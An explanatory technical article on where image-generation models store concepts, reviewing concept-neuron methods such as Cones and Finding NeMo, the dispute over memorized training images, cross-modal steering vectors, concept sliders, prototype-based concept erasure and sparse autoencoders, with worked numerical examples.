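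A unit can match trees without helping to draw them, so Bau and colleagues also forced units to zero and measured how much of the tree area disappeared. There were too many possible sets of units to try them all, so they gave each unit an adjustable setting from 0 to 1 and trained the settings to affect trees as much as possible, with a penalty for high values. As they switched off more of the top-ranked units, the church pictures lost more of their trees but kept their buildings.

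When a GAN generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units erased most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 erased most of the curtains or windows, but for tables and chairs it only made the objects smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that a GAN learns which objects are optional in a type of room. Chairs are all but essential to a conference room, and nearly every bedroom has a window.

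Forcing 20 "door" units to a high value at one spot on a building produced a door whose size, material and orientation fitted the building. The same values in the sky or on a tree produced no door. So the 20 units signal a door, but other parts of the network determine what it looks like and whether it appears.

Each of these GANs generated only one kind of scene. A text-to-image generator has to produce almost any subject with a single set of weights, so different subjects are more likely to share weights.

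### How Cones selects its "concept neurons"

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) makes the boldest claim of locality for Stable Diffusion. Its goal was to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. Earlier methods retrained some or all of the network, but *Cones* looked for a small set of "concept neurons" to set to zero.

Cones uses "neuron" to mean an individual weight in the matrices that compute keys and values in the attention layers, not an activation. Hundreds of these weights may feed into one neuron in the usual sense. "Shutting" a concept neuron therefore means permanently deleting one connection.

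The selection starts from a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{subject}} + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}.$$

The first part is the network's error when it denoises the photographs with a prompt such as "a V* cat", where V* is a rare token that serves as the subject's name. The second is its error on pictures of other cats, which keeps the network from turning every cat into this one. If a weight $\theta$ shrinks by a small fraction $s$, the loss becomes approximately

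$$L\bigl((1-s)\theta\bigr) \approx L(\theta) - s\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

So shrinking the weight lowers the loss whenever $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. For example, if the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the product is 0.1, and shrinking the weight by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.01. If the weight is −0.5 instead, the product is −0.1, and shrinking the weight by 10% raises the loss by about 0.01.

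Liu and colleagues state as a theorem that a weight is a concept neuron if and only if this product is positive. Taken literally, that would admit every weight whose shrinking helps even slightly, which could be a large share of the network. A gradient also describes only small changes, while the method sets weights all the way to zero. Their algorithm therefore follows the weights as they shrink, adds up the products along the way, and applies a cutoff $\tau$:

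$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k \odot \bigl(1 - \rho\,\theta^k \odot \nabla L(\theta^k)\bigr),$$

$$M = 1 - \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta^k \odot \nabla L(\theta^k) > \tau\Bigr).$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and $\rho$ is a small step size. The mask $M$ contains a 0 for each concept neuron and a 1 for every other weight, so multiplying the network's weights by $M$ deletes the concept neurons.

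Suppose the products for one weight are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 over three rounds, and those for another are 0.10, −0.02 and −0.06. The sums are 0.23 and 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.2, the algorithm deletes the first weight and keeps the second, although their products were equal in the first round.

In practice they use a faster version. They give each weight a multiplier that starts at 1, train the multipliers, and delete the weights whose multipliers have fallen far enough. This takes 1,000 training steps for one subject.

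### Deleting the weights makes the cat appear

Switching off tree units in the GAN removed trees, but switching off the cat's concept neurons in Cones makes the model draw the cat. Once those weights are deleted, the subject's outline appears in the attention map of V*, and the subject appears in the picture. Liu and colleagues also retrained the selected weights at various levels of numerical precision, and the results were about as good as deleting them.

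The model draws the cat only after losing these weights, so they can't be where the network stored the cat. It's more accurate to say that they prevented the model from drawing it. Information about the cat's appearance comes from the photographs and enters the model through the choice of which weights to delete. That choice is a form of training, even though it only sets weights to zero.

The sets are small as a share of the network but not as a quantity of information:

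| Subjects in the picture | Share of attention weights deleted | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32% | 1.43 MB |
| 2 | 2.43% | 3.41 MB |
| 3 | 4.54% | 4.96 MB |
| 4 | 7.01% | 7.75 MB |

A 1.43 MB list can hold the positions of hundreds of thousands of weights. Two competing methods store much more per subject, 72 MB and 3.3 GB, but 1.43 MB is still about the size of a photograph and more than enough to describe a single subject, such as a cat.

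Cones reports that the sets for different subjects can be combined. Liu and colleagues deleted every weight on either the list for a cat or the list for a wooden pot, and got pictures with both subjects without further training. With some more tuning, they put up to four subjects in one picture. For four subjects, the similarity between the pictures and the photographs was 0.653, against 0.632 for the best competing method. For one subject, two of the three competitors scored higher than Cones. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites later work reporting that Cones takes a lot of resources to train and succeeds less often as the number of subjects grows.

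Liu and colleagues explain the adding-up by how little the sets overlap. In the one layer they show, the cat and the pot share 2.42% of the concept neurons. That is low, but not as low as it sounds. Two random sets that each contain 1.32% of the weights would share only about 0.7% of their combined total. (The comparison is rough, since 1.32% is an average over many layers and subjects.)

In the same comparison, Liu and colleagues also searched for the cat and the pot together, from scratch, and compared the result with the two separate lists combined. The two versions shared 53.27% of their weights, which they call close, and for two subjects both worked about equally well. But if nearly half the selected weights can differ without much effect on the pictures, the list for a subject is only one of many that would work. That is harder to reconcile with the idea that each subject has its own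 place.

### Prompts that share their neurons

Other ways of selecting neurons give much more overlap. Liao and colleagues wanted to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 new subjects one after another without erasing the earlier ones. Their neurons are also single weights in the key and value matrices, but they use no gradient. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert c_j \rVert_2,$$

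where $c_j$ is the entry of the text vectors that the weight multiplies, collected over all the prompt's tokens. A weight scores high if it is large and if the prompt sends a strong signal through it.

As Liao and colleagues added more prompts, about 53% of the selected weights were the same for every prompt. They infer that these "general neurons" serve image generation whatever the subject. They identify these neurons with 20 varied prompts, remove them from each subject's set, and leave them unchanged during training. The remaining "concept neurons" can still overlap between subjects, so the method also penalizes changes to weights that an earlier subject uses.

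The inference is plausible, but the scoring method itself produces some of the overlap. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6. A weight of 0.9 scores 0.9 when the signal is 1.0 and 0.72 when the signal is 0.8, so it passes for both prompts. A weight of 0.2 needs a signal of 3 to pass. Large weights are therefore more likely to pass for every prompt, whatever their effect on the picture. The 53% figure shows that much of a subject's list isn't specific to that subject, but not how much of the network's computation for a cat is also used for a pot.

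In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) base their selection on the finished picture. They compute how much a small change in each parameter of the cross-attention matrices would change the CLIP score between picture and prompt, and select the parameters whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the average. By this measure, "cat" and "cat on a table" share 7 concept neurons, "cat" has 17 others, and "cat on a table" has 20 others.

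Both prompts ask for a cat, so some overlap is expected. But if a fixed set of neurons stored the cat, the whole set should appear again for a cat on a table. Only 7 neurons did, out of 17 or 24, depending on whether the 17 includes the shared ones, so adding the table replaced more than half of the set in either case.

Mansi and colleagues define a neuron as a single parameter, but a cutoff of two standard deviations would normally select thousands out of millions of parameters, not 17. They also show gradients averaged over each attention head, so one of their "neurons" may be a head's whole share of a matrix.

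They then tested two sets of neurons by zeroing them. With all 14 "dog" neurons off, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still drew dogs, so those neurons weren't necessary for the concept. With the 23 "Van Gogh" neurons off, the painter's style disappeared, but pictures for unrelated prompts, such as one for a realistic man, also got worse, so those neurons weren't specific to his style. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about a dog is spread across the network. The evidence consists of example pictures, though, so it isn't clear how often either result would hold.

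### One neuron for one memorized picture

The smallest sets of neurons found so far are for individual pictures, not for subjects. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their original captions, whatever noise it starts from, which is called verbatim memorization. In template memorization, only part of the picture recurs, such as the layout or the background.

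*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) looked at 500 such captions to find the neurons responsible. The neurons here are entries of the value vectors in cross-attention. They are activations, whereas the neurons in Cones are weights, but they don't come after a nonlinearity.

The search relies on two peculiarities of memorized captions. Some neurons are unusually active for them, and the first denoising step goes in nearly the same direction from any starting noise. For each neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the program computes

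$$z_i^l = \frac{a_i^l - \mu_i^l}{\sigma_i^l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is the neuron's activation for the caption, and $\mu_i^l$ and $\sigma_i^l$ are its average and standard deviation over ordinary captions. It first switches off every neuron with a $z$ above 5 or below −5. If the first steps from different noise are still too similar, it lowers the cutoff by 0.25 and tries again, also adding the most active neurons of each layer. Once the similarity is down to a normal level, it switches neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then singly. A neuron stays on the list only if the copying returns without it.

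For verbatim captions, the median list had 4 neurons. Two-thirds of these captions needed five or fewer, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. For template captions the median was 21, and about a third needed 50 or more. Switching off the listed neurons lowered the similarity between the pictures and the verbatim training images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. With the listed neurons off, the pictures still matched their captions, and general image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

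This is much stronger evidence of locality than a match between a unit and an object, but the list for a caption may not be the only one that works. If silencing either of two neurons would stop the copying, the program switches back on whichever it checks first, and only the other ends up on the list.

One neuron also can't plausibly contain a picture. A value neuron in this model has 768 incoming weights, one for each entry of a text vector, while the compressed latent of a single picture has 16,384 numbers. And some of the neurons are involved in copying several pictures. Two in the first cross-attention layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, together account for 17% of the verbatim captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

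### The dispute over memorized pictures

A year later, all five of these researchers helped challenge the idea that memorization is local. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found that switching off such neurons hides memorized images without removing them from the model, and that inputs other than the original caption can still produce them. The same was true of a second method, which deletes individual weights. Images that the model hadn't memorized didn't appear under the same conditions, so the test wasn't simply creating the copies itself.

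Three findings suggest that memorization isn't local. The inputs that lead to a given memorized image are scattered across the space of text vectors. They also produce different activations on the way to that image. Finally, different methods for finding the weights behind one image select inconsistent sets. Retraining the whole network removed memorized images more reliably than deleting a few selected weights.

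The dispute is still open. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, argue for locality again, at the level of heads. They compare each head's attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, to its map without the prompt, $A^u$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\langle A^c, A^u\rangle}{\lVert A^c\rVert\,\lVert A^u\rVert}.$$

The score is 0 if the prompt doesn't change where the head attends, and it rises as the two maps diverge. A few heads in the first four cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 score noticeably higher than the others on memorized captions, while scores on ordinary captions are more even. Weakening the three top-scoring heads of these layers reduced copying substantially, weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the bottom three did almost nothing.

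Hintersdorf and colleagues found most of their neurons for verbatim copying in roughly the same layers, so the two studies support each other about where the caption takes effect. But each layer of this model has only eight heads, so three heads are more than a third of a layer. The experiments also use captions already known to trigger copying. They show how such a caption leads to the picture, but not whether the picture remains in the model when that route is blocked, which Kowalczuk and colleagues tested.

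Most of this evidence comes from an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is the only model with a large public list of memorized captions, and later models, trained on data with fewer duplicates, memorize less.

### Switches are easier to find than stores

Both sides' measurements can be right. Imagine a network whose output is

$$x = (a + b)\,w.$$

Here $w$ is a list of 100,000 numbers that make up a picture. The neuron $a$ is 1 for the original caption and 0 otherwise, and the neuron $b$ is 1 for some other input and 0 otherwise.

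Silencing $a$ stops the caption from producing the picture, so a search for the smallest effective set would correctly find that this one neuron is enough. But the picture is in $w$, and the other input still produces it through $b$. A search that tests neurons one at a time would miss every entry of $w$, because silencing one changes only one of the 100,000 numbers. Such searches are good at finding single neurons that a route depends on, but bad at finding information spread across many neurons.

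If changing a small set is enough to change the output, then the output depended on that set for the inputs tested. That may be all that matters to a company that wants to stop one caption from producing one photograph, but it doesn't show that the set contains the details of the picture or that the model has no other way to produce it. To show that a set stores a penguin, an experiment would have to show that no prompt can produce a penguin without the set, and that the set's contents determine what the penguin looks like. None of the sets described here has passed both tests. The dog neurons failed the first, and Cones never ran it because its method produces a subject by removing the weights in the set.

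Memorized pictures are also the most favorable case for finding a small set, since people usually reach them through one particular caption. A dog can enter a picture through thousands of different prompts. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, compared memorization with a problem that involves whole concepts. For the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", Stable Diffusion keeps drawing the castle and leaves out the coaster. They took 300 prompts in which one concept crowds out another in this way, and 500 memorized captions, and switched off one attention head at a time. They counted a prompt as fixed if any single head in the network did the job:

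| Problem | Model | Prompts fixed by one head |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized picture | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 77.6% |
| One concept crowds out another | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 45.3% |
| One concept crowds out another | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12.0% |

Switching off two or three heads in a layer together fixed more of the memorized captions. It helped little with the crowded-out concepts, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it mostly produced damaged pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because the two problems have different criteria for success, and how a castle and a coaster compete in a prompt is a different question from how the model represents a castle. The counting rule is also generous, because it accepts a different head for each prompt. Even so, for 88% of the prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, switching off any single head failed to bring back the missing object.

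## Finding a concept's direction by comparing prompts

If a concept shifts thousands of neurons slightly, no small set of neurons will contain it, but one vector can still describe the whole shift. The simplest way to find that vector is to run two sets of inputs that differ only in the concept, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. This vector is called the difference-of-means direction, and adding it to the activations while the model generates something else is called steering.

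In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found in sentences also changes pictures, and whether one found in pictures also changes sentences. They needed models that produce both with the same weights, so they chose UniAR (8 billion weights), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). These models generate a picture one token at a time, much as a language model generates words.

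### From 100 pairs to one vector

For each concept, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to generate 100 subjects for pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. For pictures, they used an image model to draw neutral scenes and an editing model to change each scene toward each extreme of the concept, keeping everything else the same. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over all of each picture's tokens.

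At each layer, the vector is the average difference over the $N = 100$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

They scaled it to length 1 and added it to the residual stream during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes toward the opposite extreme.

Suppose the residual stream has three entries and there are three pairs:

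| Subject | Happy | Sad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | (4, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 4) |
| Teacher | (2, 5, 4) | (0, 4, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Coach | (5, 2, 6) | (1, 3, 1) | (4, −1, 5) |

The average difference is (3, 0, 4). Its second entry is 0 because the increase for the teacher and the decrease for the coach cancel. Dividing by the length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a neutral portrait has the activation (1, 2, 0), steering with $\alpha = 5$ changes it to (4, 2, 4). The reading along $v$ rises from 0.6 to 5.6, and the second entry stays at 2.

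A direction found in a real model usually has no zero entries. UniAR's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so a direction of length 1 spread evenly over them has entries of about 0.016 in size. Steering with $\alpha = 10$ then changes each entry by only about 0.16. Such a direction is dense, meaning that it involves every coordinate, but a single number still controls its strength. Subtracting an activation's component along the direction removes one dimension and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, whereas setting every coordinate involved to zero would erase the whole activation. The same arithmetic applies to the neurons of an MLP layer.

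### Eight concepts in three models

Zeng and colleagues tested eight concepts: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth (near or far), color (blue or red) and position (left or right). They steered four neighboring layers at a time (eight in Emu3.5, which is deeper), about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. For each concept, they used 20 neutral prompts and a range of steering strengths. They then had a judge model assess whether each steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one.

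They then divided the success of a vector from the other medium by the success of a vector from the same medium. If a vector from pictures succeeds 80% of the time on pictures and one from sentences succeeds 60% of the time, this ratio, which they call recovery, is 75%. These are the averages over models and layers, starting with the concepts that transferred best to text:

| Concept | Sentence vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
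|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 95% | 95% |
| Color | 97% | 88% |
| Depth | 93% | 82% |
| Chaos | 106% | 70% |
| Cleanness | 97% | 69% |
| Age | 145% | 60% |
| Size | 112% | 32% |
| Position | 8% | 1% |

Ratios above 100% come mostly from weak picture vectors in two of the models. In the middle layers, the average success of picture vectors on pictures was 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. UniAR therefore gives the most reliable comparison. Its average recovery in those layers was 84% on pictures and 74% on text.

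The judge's verdicts agreed fairly well with people's (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it checked only the target concept, so a steered picture could pass even if other things in it had changed. In a separate test, the pictures kept about 90% of their normal coherence at strengths where steering had nearly reached its full effect, while text broke down at lower strengths.

Steering toward left or right failed almost everywhere, probably in part because of the method. A vase contributes much the same to an average over all the picture's tokens whether it is on the left or the right. Steering also adds the same vector to every token, which is a poor way to make one side of a picture differ from the other. The method can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence vectors for left and right hardly affected text either, while UniAR's picture vector did move objects to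 some extent.

Some vectors had an effect even in a medium where the concept barely exists. With a vector computed from formal and colloquial sentences, people in the images wore suits and the laundry was neatly stacked. A vector computed from low-resolution pictures shortened UniAR's descriptions, in one case from 65 words to 36, and made the text express confusion. The English-to-French vector added mansard roofs and vintage cars to images, but it also made people look more feminine, although the sentence pairs differed only in language. A difference of means contains everything the model associates with the contrast, including things the researcher didn't intend.

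All eight main concepts are attributes with two opposite ends. An object such as a penguin has no opposite, so a researcher would have to compare scenes with and without one. These experiments don't show whether a single vector could add a penguin in a sensible place in the picture.

### Happy pictures and happy sentences

In UniAR's middle layers, the activations for pictures and sentences occupy separate regions. The average happy picture is 53 times closer to the average *sad* picture than to the average happy sentence. But the step from sad to happy points in a partly similar direction in both, which is a reason to expect the sentence vector for happiness to work on pictures.

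Zeng and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. The similarity was 0.60 for color, 0.47 for emotion and 0.31 for age, but about zero for size, depth and position. Two random directions would nearly always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero.

More similar vectors tended to transfer better, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.38 across all three models. The correlation reached 0.76 for sentence vectors on UniAR's pictures but was slightly negative for the corresponding case in Emu3.5.

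### Earlier directions in GANs, U-Nets and weights

Steering vectors grew out of earlier work on GANs. A GAN makes a picture from a list of random numbers, and changing that list in a consistent direction can change one attribute of the picture. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues averaged the lists that produced three pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces, and added the average for men with neutral faces. Given the resulting list, the GAN drew smiling men. Later researchers used linear classifiers and principal component analysis to find such directions.

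Diffusion models have no single list that plays this role. When Schaerf changed the starting noise, only the composition changed, and not in an organized way. A point between the text encodings for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse produced a room interior.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed the narrow middle of the U-Net as a substitute and named it h-space. Their method, Asyrp, relies on the fact that a denoising step adds two terms: an estimate $P_t$ of the finished picture, and a term $D_t$ that points back toward the current noisy one. Changing the activation $h_t$ in both has little effect, because the two changes nearly cancel. Asyrp therefore changes it only in the first. In the notation of *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), the step is

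$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\bigr) + D_t\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t)\bigr),$$

where $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is a constant for each noise level and $\Delta h_t$ is the edit. A small network learns the edit for each attribute from a pair of descriptions, one of the original and one of the target. When *CASL* (2026) used Asyrp as a comparison method, 100 training pictures were enough. Kwon and colleagues report that the same edit has a similar effect on different pictures and at different steps, and that a larger edit gives a stronger effect. But each of their generators drew only one kind of subject, such as faces, dogs or churches.

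*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) used averages and principal components to find directions, in place of the trained network. The direction for glasses also made people look older, so the researchers subtracted its component along the age direction, much as White and Cotterell separated the two senses of "bat". The method worked better on faces than on churches and bedrooms.

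Researchers still use h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to guide pictures toward a painter's style and reports that the clusters for different artists remain separate as noise increases. However, the U-Net's skip connections bypass the h-space layer. Transformers such as FLUX have no narrow middle layer, so researchers usually steer them through the residual stream or the attention layers.

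A direction can also be a change to the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained a small addition $\Delta W$ to the weight matrices of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an adjustable strength:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, which restricts the change to a few dimensions. In the simplest case, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the layer's output changes by $\alpha\,(a \cdot h)\,b$. A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, whereas the amount a slider adds depends on the activation.

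Training a slider also involves comparing prompts, but it compares noise estimates instead of activations. For an age slider, the target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) = \epsilon(c) + \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon(c_+) - \epsilon(c_-)\bigr),$$

where $c$ might be "person", $c_+$ "old person" and $c_-$ "young person", and $\eta$ sets how far to push. One pair of prompts sometimes changed race along with age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with each race named in both prompts and added up the differences. For attributes that are hard to describe, such as eyebrow shape, they trained on pairs of pictures.

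The age slider raised the match with the target description by 3.93 CLIP points, compared with 1.10 for an earlier editing method, Prompt-to-Prompt. It also changed the pictures less, scoring 0.06 on LPIPS, a measure of visible change, compared with 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. The "rusty" slider matched its target no better than Prompt-to-Prompt but changed the pictures much less. *FreeSliders* (2025) creates sliders without training and also applies them to audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one small addition to the model, whose sign determines whether the lights in a scene are on or off.

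### Averages, probes and principal components

Averaging needs matched examples, while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs labeled examples that don't have to match. The weights it learns also form a direction, perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. *ColorwAI* (2024) describes a diffusion editing method that moves along this direction. Principal component analysis needs only unlabeled activations. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. A person then has to work out what each direction means.

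The three methods can give different answers for the same layer. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is the penguin's strength plus the picture's brightness, and the second is the brightness alone. Adding one unit of penguin therefore changes the activation by (1, 0), and adding one unit of brightness changes it by (1, 1). If brightness varies a lot, the methods find the following, leaving aside the vectors' lengths:

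| Method | Direction found | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, well-matched pairs | (1, 0) | Adds a penguin |
| Averaging, penguin pictures 0.5 brighter | (1.5, 0.5) | Adds a penguin and some brightness |
| Linear probe | (1, −1) | Adds a penguin and darkens the picture |
| First principal component | about (1, 1) | Brightens the picture |

The probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives the penguin's strength exactly, whatever the brightness. But adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), to the activation (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.5, −0.5), which raises the penguin's strength from 0 to 2 and also lowers the brightness from 0.5 to −0.5. The best direction for detecting a concept can therefore be a poor one for changing it.

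The second principal component doesn't match the penguin's direction either. It has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is about (1, −1), while the penguin's direction is (1, 0). Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but their directions don't have to be perpendicular.

Averaging has the opposite weakness to the probe, because it keeps any consistent difference between the two sets of examples. If every penguin picture has snow and no other picture does, the vector will represent snow as well as penguins. Carefully matched pairs of prompts reduce this problem, but whoever writes them has to know what to hold constant.

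### Concepts with more than one direction

All three methods look for a straight direction that applies to every picture, and some concepts may not have one. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, derive a separate set of directions for each noisy picture. Broad concepts pose a different problem because they cover things that look very different. Violence, for example, includes riots, gunfights and bloody wounds.

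*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single direction misses this variety. If violence came in 16 forms with perpendicular directions, their average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each. The directions for real forms of violence are presumably more similar, which would make their average more useful.

To find several directions, they wrote pairs of matching prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without it, and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate four pictures for each prompt. CLIP's image encoder turned every picture into a vector. They subtracted each "without" vector from each "with" vector, which gave 16 differences per pair of prompts. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to cluster the differences, and took the center of each cluster as a prototype. They used 16 prototypes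 for each harmful concept, two for a character such as Snoopy, and one for an artist's style.

They then trained a string of artificial word vectors to match each prototype. When a user enters a prompt, the program selects the closest of these strings, $p$, and steers the noise estimate away from it:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{guided}} - \beta\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr).$$

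Here $\epsilon_{\text{guided}}$ is the usual estimate with classifier-free guidance, and $\beta$ sets the strength. If no prototype is close enough to the prompt, the program does not change the estimate.

On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, the share of pictures that a detector flagged as inappropriate fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. The best competing method reached 5.7%, so this comparison gives little support to the idea of several directions. In a more relevant test, which varied only the number of prototypes, detections of sexual content fell as the number rose from 1 to 16. The pictures also matched their prompts less well, so part of the drop may have come from stronger interference with the pictures in general. With 32 or more prototypes, the pictures matched their prompts better again and suppression remained strong, which suggests that covering more forms of the concept did help.

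K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, so finding 16 clusters doesn't mean that violence has 16 forms. Some are also odd. Five of the 16 for "illegal activity" concern graffiti, and one for "violence" is closest to words such as "stadiums" and "cheerleader". Cai and colleagues attribute the graffiti to the captions in Stable Diffusion's training data. Their clusters come from CLIP's description of finished pictures, so although they show that violent pictures differ from harmless ones in several ways, the generator's own activations may not use a separate direction for each difference.

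### Steering along a direction the model doesn't use

A vector can change the picture without being the one the model normally relies on. In a control test, Zeng and colleagues steered text with the average of a sentence vector and a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the sentence vector, so the average points about 45 degrees away from it. The average success rate was still 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the sentence vector alone. A vector that only partly matches a useful direction can work if the steering is strong enough, so successful steering doesn't identify the direction precisely.

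For depth in UniAR, the cosine similarity between the sentence vector and the picture vector was only 0.03 in the middle layers, so pictures of near and far objects hardly differ along the sentence vector. Adding the sentence vector was still 85% as successful as adding the picture vector at making objects look nearer or farther, so later layers evidently respond to changes along the sentence vector.

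A vector from the same medium is more likely to be one the model uses, because real examples differ along it on average. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors. A stronger test would be to subtract each activation's component along the vector during ordinary generation and check whether the concept disappears. This test could still miss a direction the model uses if another direction could produce the concept without it.

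In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Early in training, the models produced something closer to one of the familiar kinds. At that stage, changing the models' internal representations could already produce small blue circles, but the ordinary input could do so only much later.

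## Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion 1.4

Comparing prompts finds a direction only for a concept the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from activations alone, and people work out afterwards what each one means. Researchers first used SAEs on language models to separate features that a layer holds in superposition.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the start, middle and end of a 50-step run, so their results show how features change as the picture forms.

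### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder that makes latents compresses a picture into fewer numbers. An SAE instead expands an activation into a longer list, but almost every number in the list has to be 0. An encoder computes the list $s$ from the activation $h$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\bigr), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

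Training sets the $W$ matrices and the $b$ terms. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and replaces the rest with 0. Each column $f_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder describes the activation as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength:

$$h \approx b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i s_i f_i.$$

Suppose the activation at one position is (2.2, 2.1, 1.5), the dictionary has five features, and $k$ is 2. Suppose also that the $b$ terms are zero and that the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction:

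| Feature | Direction | Reading | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Glacier | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Taxi | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bicycle | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Desert | (0, 0, −1) | −1.5 | 0 |

The decoder returns 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.5). The SAE has turned three numbers that are hard to interpret into "penguin 3, glacier 1.5", although people chose the names and the SAE only numbers its features. The rebuilt activation is off by (0.4, −0.3, 0), the taxi reading that TopK removed. Removing it makes the description cleaner if it was only interference, but loses information if there was a small taxi in the background.

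Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert h - h'\rVert^2$. Some SAEs have no TopK and add an L1 penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$L = \lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|.$$

Penalizing the number of active features would be closer to the goal, but a count gives no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of the features it uses. For a single feature with true strength $a$ and estimated strength $s$, the loss $(a-s)^2 + \lambda s$ is smallest at $s = a - \lambda/2$. TopK avoids this underestimate, but it pushes the SAE to find $k$ features even at positions where there is less to describe.

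Some features stop activating during training. An inactive feature gets no gradient from the main loss, so it tends to stay dead. Surkov and colleagues therefore added a second term:

$$L = \lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert h - h'_{\text{aux}}\rVert^2,$$

where $h'_{\text{aux}}$ is a reconstruction from 256 dead features. They counted a feature as dead after 10 million examples without activity, and found none at the end of training.

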